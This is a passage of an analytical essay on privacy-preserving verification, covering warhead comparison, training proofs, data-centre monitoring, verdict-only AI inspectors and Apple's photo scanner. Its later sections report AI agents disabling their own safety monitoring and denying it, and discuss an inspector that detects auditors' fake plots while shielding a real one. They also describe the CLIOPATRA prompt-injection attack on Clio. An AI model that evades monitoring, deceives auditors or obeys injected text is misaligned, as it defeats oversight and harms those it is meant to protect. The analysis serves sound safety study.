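Suppose the host offers a fake that lets through 3,600 bubbles at the first position instead of 3,200. With an honest preload, the inspector would count 5,400 instead of 5,000, a difference of more than five times the normal variation. The host could preload 1,400 bubbles for the fake and 1,800 for the reference warhead, so that both counts came to 5,000. But it doesn't know which detector the inspector will use with which object. If she swaps them, she will count 5,400 behind the fake and 4,600 behind the reference warhead. Like Alice, the host has an even chance of being exposed in each round if the measurement is sensitive enough to show the mismatch.

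A host that cheats also puts its secrets at risk, because any total other than 5,000 reveals something about the preload and therefore about the warhead. An honest host could also expose its secrets by accident. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories point out in their review, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, that if the neutron source never came on, the detectors would display the entire preload. Slight misalignments could also leak a little information at each inspection, and the leaks could add up over the years.

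As a remedy, Glaser and Goldston suggest that someone photograph the detectors after the measurement, without looking at them, and leave the film undeveloped. The host then examines the detectors in private. If they look as they should, the host releases them to the inspector, who can develop the film to check that nobody has tampered with them. A host that refused to release them would keep its secret but would presumably have to explain the refusal.

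### What the experiments showed

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on arrangements of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes, using seven detectors and an N(max) of about 1,200. When the test item matched the reference item, the totals were consistent with chance. They detected three of their four fakes with near certainty: a mirror image of the reference, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing.

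In the fourth fake, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. A genuine item would give a result at least as unusual as this fake's about 1.3 per cent of the time, so the fake looked suspicious but might have passed under a lenient rule. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small. They tested at only one angle and one neutron energy, and used no nuclear material.

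They also worked out the odds for a larger inspection. Suppose the host presents nine items, all fake, for comparison with one genuine reference warhead. Its best strategy is to prepare nine sets of detectors that suit the fakes and one that suits the reference warhead. The inspector assigns the sets at random, so there is one chance in ten that the reference warhead gets the right set and everything appears normal. Otherwise there is a mismatch, and if the measurement misses a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the host's overall chance of success is

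1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 19 per cent.

Philippe and colleagues think this might be enough to deter cheating, and further rounds would reduce it. But repetition takes much longer for warheads than for computers. Marleau and colleagues say each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, and doubt that inspectors could do many more than a few dozen on each object.

In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a different method on real uranium. Uranium-235, the kind used in bombs, absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies. The researchers compare the number of neutrons that get through at one such energy with the number at an energy where this strong absorption doesn't occur. They also place a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, so that inspectors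 can't work out how much uranium the warhead itself contains. The ratio of the two counts was about 0.37 for highly enriched uranium and 0.48 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard errors.

Kowitt and colleagues built an information barrier from about 500 simple electronic components, all large enough to X-ray or take apart, and no computer chips, so both sides might realistically be able to check it. However, they tested it on flat pieces of metal and have not yet tried to detect a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape.

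Repeated measurements may reveal secrets in a related MIT scheme, even though each reading is a single number. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, simulated 1,030 slightly noisy readings from different positions and reconstructed the layers inside simple spherical objects. They assumed perfect symmetry and left out the foil that the scheme uses to disguise the readings, so they haven't broken the scheme. Still, a treaty based on it should probably limit the number of readings, much as Drexler's query budget limits questions. In Glaser and colleagues' protocol, by contrast, more readings of a perfectly matched item only produce more numbers close to 5,000.

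All these methods can show only that one object is like another. If the reference and all the inspected items were identical empty containers, the items would pass. Marleau and colleagues "saw no way around" the need for a warhead that inspectors already believe is real. Taking one from a deployed missile is a sensible solution, since a country that armed its own missiles with dummies would be giving up its deterrent. But this relies on a judgement about the host's motives, which neither physics nor cryptography can confirm. The inspectors would also need the reference warhead at every later inspection, so both sides would have to guard it for years.

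Kowitt and colleagues report that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another's nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

### Proofs about AI training

Some researchers want similar methods for agreements on AI. An agreement might set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. A developer could show that it had complied by giving inspectors its code, its training data and its model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but few developers or governments would agree to that.

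In theory, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof instead of handing over its data and weights. It first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the data and weights that prevents it from substituting different ones later. It then expresses the training as a huge set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them, without revealing those numbers.

Many of these systems turn the equations into claims about polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points instead of checking the equations one at a time. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once, so if two lines agree at a point chosen at random from billions, they are almost certainly the same line. One such test can be far more convincing than one of Bob's choices between two pairs of buckets.

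Such a proof can be checked very quickly. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop checked the final proof, about four megabytes long, in less than a fifth of a second. Producing the proof takes much longer. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a 2024 system that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a fairly small image-recognition network. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one step of fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, now takes two to four minutes for much larger language models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

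That is still about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, three months of training would take roughly 250 years to prove on the same hardware. The ratio would probably be higher for training a model from scratch, since the fine-tuning method adjusts only a small add-on to the model.

Proofs that a particular model produced an answer are much closer to practical use. Xia and colleagues list a company's system that handles 53 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on a single chip, for a model with 31 billion parameters. A customer could use such a proof to check that a provider hadn't substituted a cheaper model, but it would not show how the provider had trained the model.

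Liang and colleagues consider proving a full training run too computationally demanding, so they test the finished model instead. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the committed model's score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. An auditor could use this method to check that a secret model refuses the dangerous requests in the test. But a good score isn't evidence of how much computing went into the model, so the method can't enforce a compute threshold.

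### Accounting for a whole data centre

Even if proofs of training took little compute, a developer could prove that it had trained a small, permitted model while using the rest of its chips to train a forbidden one. To show that a data centre kept to a limit, someone has to account for everything its chips did.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they were training, so that inspectors could later repeat parts of the training and check the developer's account of it. More recent proposals also rely on sampling. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record the traffic between a group of AI chips and the outside world for later checking. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows how inspectors could reproduce a random sample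 of a model's recorded answers exactly, down to the last bit.

The number of samples they need depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the total number of records. If 1 per cent of the records are false, 459 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, whether the data centre has produced a million answers or a trillion. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could do the checking. However, this isn't a zero-knowledge method, because the machine that repeats the work needs the model and the sampled questions. Both sides therefore have to trust that machine. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes sealed hardware for similar spot checks on fine-tuning.

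A simpler idea is to monitor electricity use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter outside the chips that can detect this rhythm even when the operator hides the training among ordinary use of existing models. In long training runs, it catches most such attempts within a day. The meter detects training without examining its contents. An operator can make it less reliable by varying the amount of real work in each step, though this might also slow the training.

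Inspectors can also visit data centres in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates these inspections as usable now, although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think the United States could within about a year introduce some checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. There doesn't seem to have been a public pilot in which rival states verified each other's AI training.

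### Warheads and computers that nobody declares

In every proof described so far, the host or developer first declares something, such as a warhead or a data centre, and then proves something about it. A country could therefore prove that it has destroyed 500 real warheads while hiding another 50 in a tunnel. Glaser and Goldston's slides call covert warheads a very important problem but don't discuss it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes tamper-resistant devices for AI chips, acknowledges that these devices can't show what happens in data centres that don't have them. Similarly, a biologist who proves that her DNA synthesizer made only harmless sequences could still own a second one.

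Better cryptography won't solve this problem, because a commitment fixes only the data that someone chooses to commit to, and a cheat will leave out the hidden site. Somebody therefore has to look for hidden sites by other means. For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspections, satellite and infrared images, data-centre suppliers' records, and whistleblower protection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says the authorities would very likely know about large groups of chips, but warns that violators might use small secret data centres. If developers could spread their training across many small sites, inspections and satellite images would become less useful, though whistleblowers could still expose them.

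Violations are easier to find if inspectors track a scarce ingredient, such as AI chips, from the factory onwards. If they know how many chips exist and where almost all of them are, the number missing limits what anyone could be hiding. But a small tracking error could still conceal a large violation. If factories had made 10 million advanced chips and inspectors lost track of 1 per cent, 100,000 would be missing, enough for a very large data centre. Cryptography can help keep such accounts confidential. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a system for exchanging warhead declarations and tracking warheads, to complement other kinds of monitoring.

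Searching for hidden sites also gives up some of the privacy that the proofs protect. Satellites photograph everyone's buildings, suppliers' records include harmless customers, and inspectors who enter the wrong warehouse see whatever is inside. Governments may accept this when the search covers a limited number of industrial sites. Bostrom's lone plotter is a much harder case, since he will declare nothing and may not need any scarce ingredient that inspectors could track.

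## AI inspectors that report only a verdict

A lone plotter declares nothing, but he may leave traces in his messages, purchases and searches. Harmless people leave similar traces. Someone who buys a fermentation tank, rents a garage and tells a friend that the whole town will soon be talking about him may be planning an attack or opening a brewery. Somebody usually has to read everything and understand how it fits together to tell which. One proposal is to give this job to an AI system in a sealed environment. It would see everything, send out only a narrow verdict such as "yes" or "no", and then retain nothing it had read. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler sketches a scheme in which AI may follow any clue but report only specific signs of a threat, and this scheme needs something of this kind.

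### Why matching lists is not enough

SecureDNA can work on disguised data because experts decided beforehand which sequences are dangerous, but nobody can list every combination of messages and purchases that amounts to a plot. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) give the example of two parties with confidential lists of suspicious bank accounts. One list includes a shell company that routes funds and a customer who makes deposits just under $10,000. The other includes a front business with pass-through transfers and an account that splits its deposits to stay below the threshold. Private set intersection would find no match, though any competent reader would see the same two patterns in both lists.

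In theory, secure computation could run a whole language model on encrypted text. Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes per token to do this with a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. If the model wrote 200 tokens of reasoning before giving its verdict, a single case would take almost 17 hours. Zero-knowledge proofs of AI answers are much faster, but they can't replace this method because the computer that produces the proof has to work on readable text. Sealed hardware slows a model by less than 7 per cent in the benchmarks that Duddu and He cite.

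### A model as the trusted third party

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) that a capable model could serve as a trusted third party where people lack one. They call their proposal a trusted capable model environment. In their simplest example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The two agree on a model, a question, the form of the inputs (whole numbers) and the only permitted outputs, "first" and "second". Cryptographers solved this problem decades ago without AI, but the same arrangement could also handle questions that nobody knows how to turn into equations.

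The proposal has three conditions. The model must be stateless, keeping nothing from one case to the next. Fixed rules must govern what goes in and what comes out, and the people involved must be able to verify that the agreed model, question and limits are in force. The model must also be good enough at the task and behave as everyone expects. Shumailov and colleagues say that developers can only partly meet these conditions so far.

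They also imagine a very strict version, in which the model is built into its own chip. Inspectors X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints. A metal cage blocks radio signals, the memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the chip can output only a number from 1 to 10.

In one of their more realistic examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data safely, and the company wants to protect its business secrets. They agree on a model and a question, and the model gets access to the company's code and database. The model can output only "yes" or "no", and both sides are told if the answer is "yes". In another example, a landlord uses a model to check camera recordings at the end of each day for severe damage to a rented business property. This is less reassuring, since the cameras record the tenants all day and somebody has to keep the recordings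 safe until the model has checked them.

Reporting only a verdict is a strong protection in any single case, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. But 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one possibility among a million. An official who could freely change the question could extract almost anything, so either the question must stay fixed or the number of questions must be strictly limited.

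An AI inspector that retains nothing after reading each message would miss any plot whose messages look harmless individually. Because a plot may unfold over months, somebody has to store the messages and present them to the inspector together. That archive is then the main thing to protect, even if the model retains nothing.

Shumailov and colleagues concede in a footnote that their scheme replaces one trusted third party with another. They argue that it requires a weaker kind of trust, because people would rely on the model's built-in limits rather than on somebody's honesty. They also accept that the scheme's guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, partly because ordinary language is imprecise. The regulator, for instance, asks whether the company stores data in a way that would "endanger the customer", and nobody can prove mathematically that a model has applied that phrase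 correctly.

In their own test, they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether colourings of 1,000 random networks gave neighbouring points different colours. It recognised 14 per cent of the correct colourings and was right 35 per cent of the time overall. The model dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence of what an inspector could do today. The model succeeded more often at writing a correct program for the check, which suggests leaving exact calculations to ordinary software.

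### How a chip shows which program it is running

Most practical versions of the idea use a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that the computer's owner can't read or interfere with what is inside. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make suitable chips, and the large cloud companies rent them out.

A person far away can check what is running in the enclave through a procedure called remote attestation:

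1. She sends the enclave a new random number.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the program in the enclave. It signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that never leaves the hardware.
3. She checks the signature with the matching public key, and compares the hash with that of the program she expected.

Changing a single character of the program would change the hash. The random number stops the owner from replaying an answer the chip gave before someone swapped the program.

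Duddu and He extend this to the model's weights, the data it reads and the answer it gives. The resulting certificate shows that a particular model gave a particular answer about particular data, without revealing the data. In their tests, the certificates added less than 0.2 per cent to the running time, apart from about a minute at the start to hash the weights.

Attestation establishes which program is running but not whether it is a good one. Someone has to examine the program and the model beforehand, and someone also has to decide who may approve a replacement. Shumailov and colleagues note that full public checking requires an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. But a plotter could then test messages on his own copy until he found ones that passed. This is the conflict between security and accountability that Garfinkel described. Showing the weights only to independent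 auditors would reduce the risk, but everyone else would have to trust the auditors.

### A first working version

Duddu and He built what they describe as the first system of this type, using three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in sealed hardware. The models answer in free text, so they can repeat secrets even though the hardware is sealed. When the researchers asked questions designed to extract private details, the unprotected models revealed some in about half to all of the cases, depending on the model and the task.

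Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions, and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites it if necessary. Leaks fell to 4 per cent of cases or fewer. That figure may be slightly too low, because they counted paraphrased leaks using another copy of the model that had checked the answers, and it might have missed the same leaks both times. Their simpler count of secrets repeated word for word gave similar results.

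An inspector limited to "yes" or "no" would avoid most of this leakage. It would also need little computing power. The fastest of the three models took about 2 seconds to process a short record. At that speed, roughly 1,400 of the chips it ran on could read one such record every day for each person in a country of 60 million. These are small models and short records, but limits on computing power alone would not prevent a government from building an inspector for everybody.

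### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

AI companies already use models to read conversations that their staff would otherwise have to read. The best-documented system is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in December 2024 to study how people use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster that comes from too few people. A model then describes each remaining cluster, again without private details, and another check removes descriptions that still contain some. Analysts see only the descriptions that pass this check.

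To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. In a privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final clusters. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, the $140 per person that Bostrom imagined spending on a year of surveillance would cover nearly 290,000 conversations.

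When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. A small number of authorised employees may read the suspicious conversations. Anthropic found, for example, a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. No individual conversation broke the rules, and only the pattern across them revealed the accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic does not automatically punish anyone based on Clio's clusters alone.

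They also used Clio to find mistakes in Anthropic's other safety software, which had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their characters could do. It had also missed things, flagging only 31 per cent of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. But Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it can't pick out a single case of extreme misuse, which is all that Bostrom's lone attacker might produce.

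Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each received results from about 250,000 conversations without seeing the conversations themselves. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before releasing it, and removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of them. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

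According to the appendix, about 3 per cent of conversations in the original validation did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the model's instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong in every one unless it has the option of answering "nothing". The published accuracy figures also cover only the topics of conversations. The original study did not validate answers to questions that call for judgement, such as how the user felt or whether someone is planning a murder.

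Anthropic used the system again before the American midterm elections. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests violating the company's election rules made up about 0.002 per cent of 250,000 conversations from one week. If that is the system's unedited output, it wrongly flagged at most about one harmless conversation in 50,000, a much lower rate than the imaginary sensor's 0.1 per cent of people. But the figure doesn't show how many violations the system missed.

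*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Google has built using secure enclaves. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* explains that a model inside the enclaves answers questions about each conversation, such as whether the user is frustrated. Only differentially private totals leave the enclaves, so the system offers stronger privacy guarantees than Clio but can't be used to find a plotter.

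### An inspector that reports to the customer

The closest existing system to a verdict-only inspector is Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026. Many companies had insisted that Anthropic delete their conversations immediately, so its software could only check each request in isolation. It could therefore miss an attack spread over many requests, since each step may look harmless. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack Anthropic had found on about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

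Under the new system, the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic's software looks for suspicious patterns across them. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains none of the conversation text, and the customer's security team investigates. According to Pogorelec, nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. This is a sensible answer to the archive problem, because the customer keeps the archive and already owned the data. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026, according to the technology news site The Stack.

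This arrangement works well when the customer is the victim. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) mentions criminals who steal a company's login details, which the company will want to know about. But a company planning an attack itself would also receive the warning, and could ignore it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that even an honest customer has to provide the people who check the alerts. There seem to be no published figures on how many alerts are false or how many attacks the software misses.

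Ordinary users have less protection from human readers. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) tells them that it may analyse conversations flagged for safety review, and use them to train models for its safety team. An automated system thus decides which conversations people may look at, much as a sniffer dog decides whose bag an officer opens. (Whether the automated reading is itself an intrusion is a separate moral question.)

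### Mistakes, deception and broken seals

When threats are rare, most of an AI inspector's alarms can be false, as with any other sensor. An inspector that understands what it reads should raise fewer false alarms, since it can read the brewer's business plan and dismiss his fermentation tank as a threat. But if it reports only "yes", the police have no reasons to assess and nothing to show the suspect, so they will probably have to read everything themselves. Naming the three or four messages that led to the verdict would reveal more, but it would let an investigator dismiss many false alarms without reading the rest.

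Unlike a sniffer dog, a language model may follow instructions hidden in what it inspects. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio in which planted conversations exposed private medical details from up to 65 per cent of the artificial chats they targeted. An automated privacy check often failed to detect the leak. A yes-or-no output would have blocked it, but wouldn't stop a plotter from using similar methods to change a "yes" to a "no".

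Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, because outsiders don't learn when a study took place until it has ended. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the details in advance, and that the audit at Imperial College did not test for this. They think only formal guarantees are enough. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* similarly criticises Clio's protections as hard to formalise and liable to weaken as models change. These critics have a good case when the aim is to publish statistics, but an inspector that has to identify individuals will have to rely on methods without such guarantees.

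The sealed hardware can fail too. Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers may infer secrets from how long a computation takes or how much power it uses, and Duddu and He exclude attacks on the hardware from their guarantees. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret signing keys from widely used enclaves. With such a key, a server's owner could run a different program and still produce a valid attestation for the approved one. This is especially worrying here because the enclave is supposed to restrain whoever runs the inspector, and that person has physical access to it. Manufacturers can repair some of these flaws, but people would still have to trust the manufacturers.

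### An inspector its auditors can't follow

An AI system may also pursue aims that its developers did not intend. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An inspector with aims of its own could do harm without leaving its sealed environment, because its verdicts decide whom the police investigate. Investigators would eventually notice if it accused innocent people, because they would keep finding nothing, but they probably wouldn't notice if it protected a plotter, since nobody investigates the people it clears.

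Auditors can look for such failures by planting fake plots among the real data. As with the spot checks on data centres, 459 fake plots would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing an inspector that misses one plot in a hundred. But this assumes the inspector treats fake plots like real ones. An inspector far more capable than its auditors might recognise the fakes, flag them all and still let a real plot through. Auditors would also learn little from the test about an inspector that ignored only one very specific kind of plot.

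Erasing the model's memory doesn't solve this, because copies of the same model tend to reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. They could all protect the same plot without communicating. Using models from different developers would help if the models had different faults, but developers often train their models on similar data with similar methods.

Great ability would also have advantages. A better inspector should raise fewer false alarms and be harder for a plotter to fool. Auditors could check a "yes" without matching the inspector's ability, because a plot is much easier to recognise than to find. The inspector could point to a few messages and a receipt, and an ordinary detective could judge whether they were evidence of a plot. Checking a "no" is harder because no short list of messages can show that a person is harmless. The auditors would have to read everything and understand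 it as well as the inspector does.

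## Scanning personal devices: a test of whether purposes stay narrow

An inspector that only recognised copies of known files would be much easier to audit than one that had to interpret everything it scanned. Technology companies have long used such software to find pictures of child sexual abuse on their own servers. In 2021 Apple proposed client-side scanning, in which the search runs on people's own phones and computers. The plan covered only the United States at first, but could eventually have reached more than a billion devices. Apple's plan and the European Union's long dispute over similar searches are the closest thing to a large-scale test of whether a search of everyone's private data for one kind of contraband stays limited to it.

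The comparison with Bostrom's plotters is imperfect. A scanner for child abuse images that finds half the offenders does a lot of good, whereas missing a single plotter may be fatal to civilization. Software can recognise known pictures by their fixed form, which new plots lack. Apple's customers could also have avoided the search by not using its online photo storage, but a system against mass murder could hardly let people opt out. In both cases, though, once a narrow search of everybody's data exists, justified by something nearly everyone abhors, a government may be tempted to use it for other things.

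### Apple's design

The software would have checked photos on the device just before they went to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage. Apple (2021) described the procedure in a review of the system's security:

1. The phone calculates a fingerprint of each photo, called a NeuralHash. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, but this one is designed to stay the same when someone resizes the picture, crops it slightly or turns it black and white.
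2. The phone compares the fingerprint with an encrypted list of fingerprints of known abuse images. The comparison is blinded, as in SecureDNA, so the phone can't tell whether the photo matched.
3. The phone uploads the photo with a "safety voucher", which contains the fingerprint and a small copy of the picture in encrypted form. Every matching voucher gives Apple one share of the key that it needs to read them.
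4. Apple's servers can read the matching vouchers only when the account has enough matches, initially about 30. The phone also mixes in dummy vouchers, so that Apple can't count the matches of anyone below the threshold.
5. An employee looks at the small copies. If they show child abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that works with the police.

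Apple compared 100 million harmless photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches, about one in 33 million. To be safe, it assumed a rate of one in a million when it chose the threshold for flagging an account. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) puts the resulting risk of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. With a billion accounts, that would be less than one innocent person flagged every thousand years.

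The threshold of 30 matches provides most of the protection against false alarms. At the assumed rate, someone with a million photos would have one false match on average, but if the errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be only about 10⁻³³. A system looking for a bomb plot could not use such a high threshold as easily, because a plotter may leave only one or two incriminating traces.

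### Deliberate mistakes

Apple's figure covers only accidental false matches, not those people cause deliberately. A version of NeuralHash was already in the iPhone's software, and programmers needed barely two weeks to extract it. *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports that within 48 hours of NeuralHash's publication, anonymous people had altered pictures so that their fingerprints matched those of quite different ones, and had published a toolkit for making more. Researchers also found accidental false matches in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images.

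An attacker could send someone harmless-looking pictures with the fingerprints of abuse images and hope that they end up in iCloud. WhatsApp made this easier by saving received pictures to the phone's photo library by default. But the list on the phone is encrypted, so the attacker would have to get the fingerprints of real abuse images some other way. About 30 of the pictures would have to match, first on the phone and then in a second, secret fingerprint test on Apple's servers. A reviewer would then see that they were harmless. The attack therefore seems more likely to waste reviewers' time than to get an innocent person arrested.

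Offenders could more easily use the same methods to avoid detection. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost invisible changes got 99.9 per cent of the images past fingerprint scanners. A scanner that accepted looser matches would catch more of the altered pictures but also flag far more harmless ones. Scanning would still catch offenders who don't alter their pictures, and there may be many of them, but a careful plotter would presumably take the trouble to do so.

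### A scanner that can look for anything

Most of Apple's critics worried less about errors than about what else the scanner might search for. More than 90 civil society groups urged the company to abandon the plan, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes*. *Bugs in our pockets*, which 14 computer security experts first released in October 2021, makes this argument most fully. One of them, Ronald Rivest, also helped design SecureDNA, so the objection is not to blinded matching itself.

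A fingerprint is a number, so the software treats it the same way whether the original picture shows child abuse or the Tiananmen protests. Abelson and colleagues conclude that "only policy decisions" keep the search from spreading to other material that governments dislike. Whoever controls a scanner can give it a new target by changing the list of fingerprints, whereas nobody can retrain a drug dog to find banned books. The public couldn't easily notice the change, because the list has to stay secret and most people can't legally possess the original pictures.

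The scanner's location makes this worse. A search on a company's server can reach only what people have chosen to upload. Apple limited its scanner to photos on their way to iCloud, but Abelson and colleagues say a small change would let it examine anything on the phone, including notes the owner never meant to share. Such a search would also cost very little. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, and that expense helps limit how many phones the police tap.

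Apple promised to refuse any government that asked it to add other pictures. Abelson and colleagues doubt it could always keep this promise, because it had already moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store.

A company can more easily refuse to build something new than to adjust something it already runs, so installing a scanner would make it harder for Apple to resist a government. Apple controls the phone's software anyway, and a government powerful enough to make it change the list could perhaps make it install a scanner from scratch. But when the FBI demanded software in 2016 to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, Apple resisted partly on the ground that no such software existed and a court shouldn't force Apple to write it, which it could not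 have said about a scanner already installed on every phone.

Supporters of client-side scanning have a simpler case, which *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Landau, 2021) summarises before rejecting it. They argue that the search takes place on the phone and leaks nothing about its contents if there are no forbidden pictures on it, so innocent people have nothing to fear. Apple also pointed out that its method would reveal less than the usual practice of scanning everything on a server. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that maintains one of the main lists of abuse images, argued in 2025 that matching known images works, is already in use and preserves privacy. These are good arguments for the scanner as Apple designed it, but to answer the critics, its defenders also have to show that it would stay as designed.

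### Proving what is on a secret list

Apple tried to make secret changes to the list difficult. It would include a fingerprint only if child safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied it independently. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that Apple announced this rule after the first wave of criticism. Users worldwide would get the same list as part of the same operating system, so Apple couldn't secretly give a dissident a different one. Apple would also publish a short hash of the whole encrypted list, which people could compare with the hash on their own phones. An auditor could visit Apple and confirm that the list contained only entries the organisations had in common.

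On his website Educated Guesswork, the security engineer Eric Rescorla asked why people should have to rely on an auditor. Apple could in principle publish a zero-knowledge proof that it had compiled the list correctly, and anyone could check it. In 2023 Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, computer scientists at Princeton, worked out several proofs of this general kind. One lets outside groups publicly certify, without revealing the list, that they have approved it. Another shows that a particular lawful picture, such as a famous photograph of a protest, is not on the list. They also designed a way to guarantee that people eventually find out if the system has wrongly flagged their pictures.

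Such proofs would make it much harder for Apple to cheat, but they can't establish that the pictures behind the fingerprints show child abuse. Someone has to look at the pictures, and everyone else has to believe that person. Requiring two countries to agree helps only if they are independent of each other, and Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do with a joint list from Russia and Belarus.

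Even honest curators could be fooled. A corrupt official might alter a real abuse image until it had the same fingerprint as a photograph of a political rival. The curators would see child abuse and approve the image. The Princeton method could expose this because it tests the fingerprint and not the image behind it, but only if someone asked about the photograph of the rival. The curators also couldn't answer questions about every picture, because offenders would then use the service to find out which of their own pictures were still unknown.

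All these proofs show only what is currently on the list. If parliament passed a law adding terrorist propaganda to it, the proofs would still be correct, but they would now confirm that the list contained two approved kinds of picture.

### Apple changes its mind

Apple postponed the scanner in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It said it would instead improve a feature that warns children about nude pictures, in a statement that iClarified's *Apple Abandons Planned 'Backdoor' for iPhone* (2022) reproduces. On the same day, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos, which prevents even Apple from reading the photos of people who switch it on.

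Apple explained its decision the following August, in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety group that had pressed it to reconsider. The company largely adopted its critics' argument. It warned that looking for one kind of material "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and that people might then want to search encrypted messages as well (Apple, 2023). According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), it also feared giving data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. Apple sells phones partly on their reputation for privacy, so its change of mind is not independent evidence that the critics were right. But it shows that the company best placed to run such a scanner no longer wanted to be responsible for keeping its purpose narrow.

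### The European regulation

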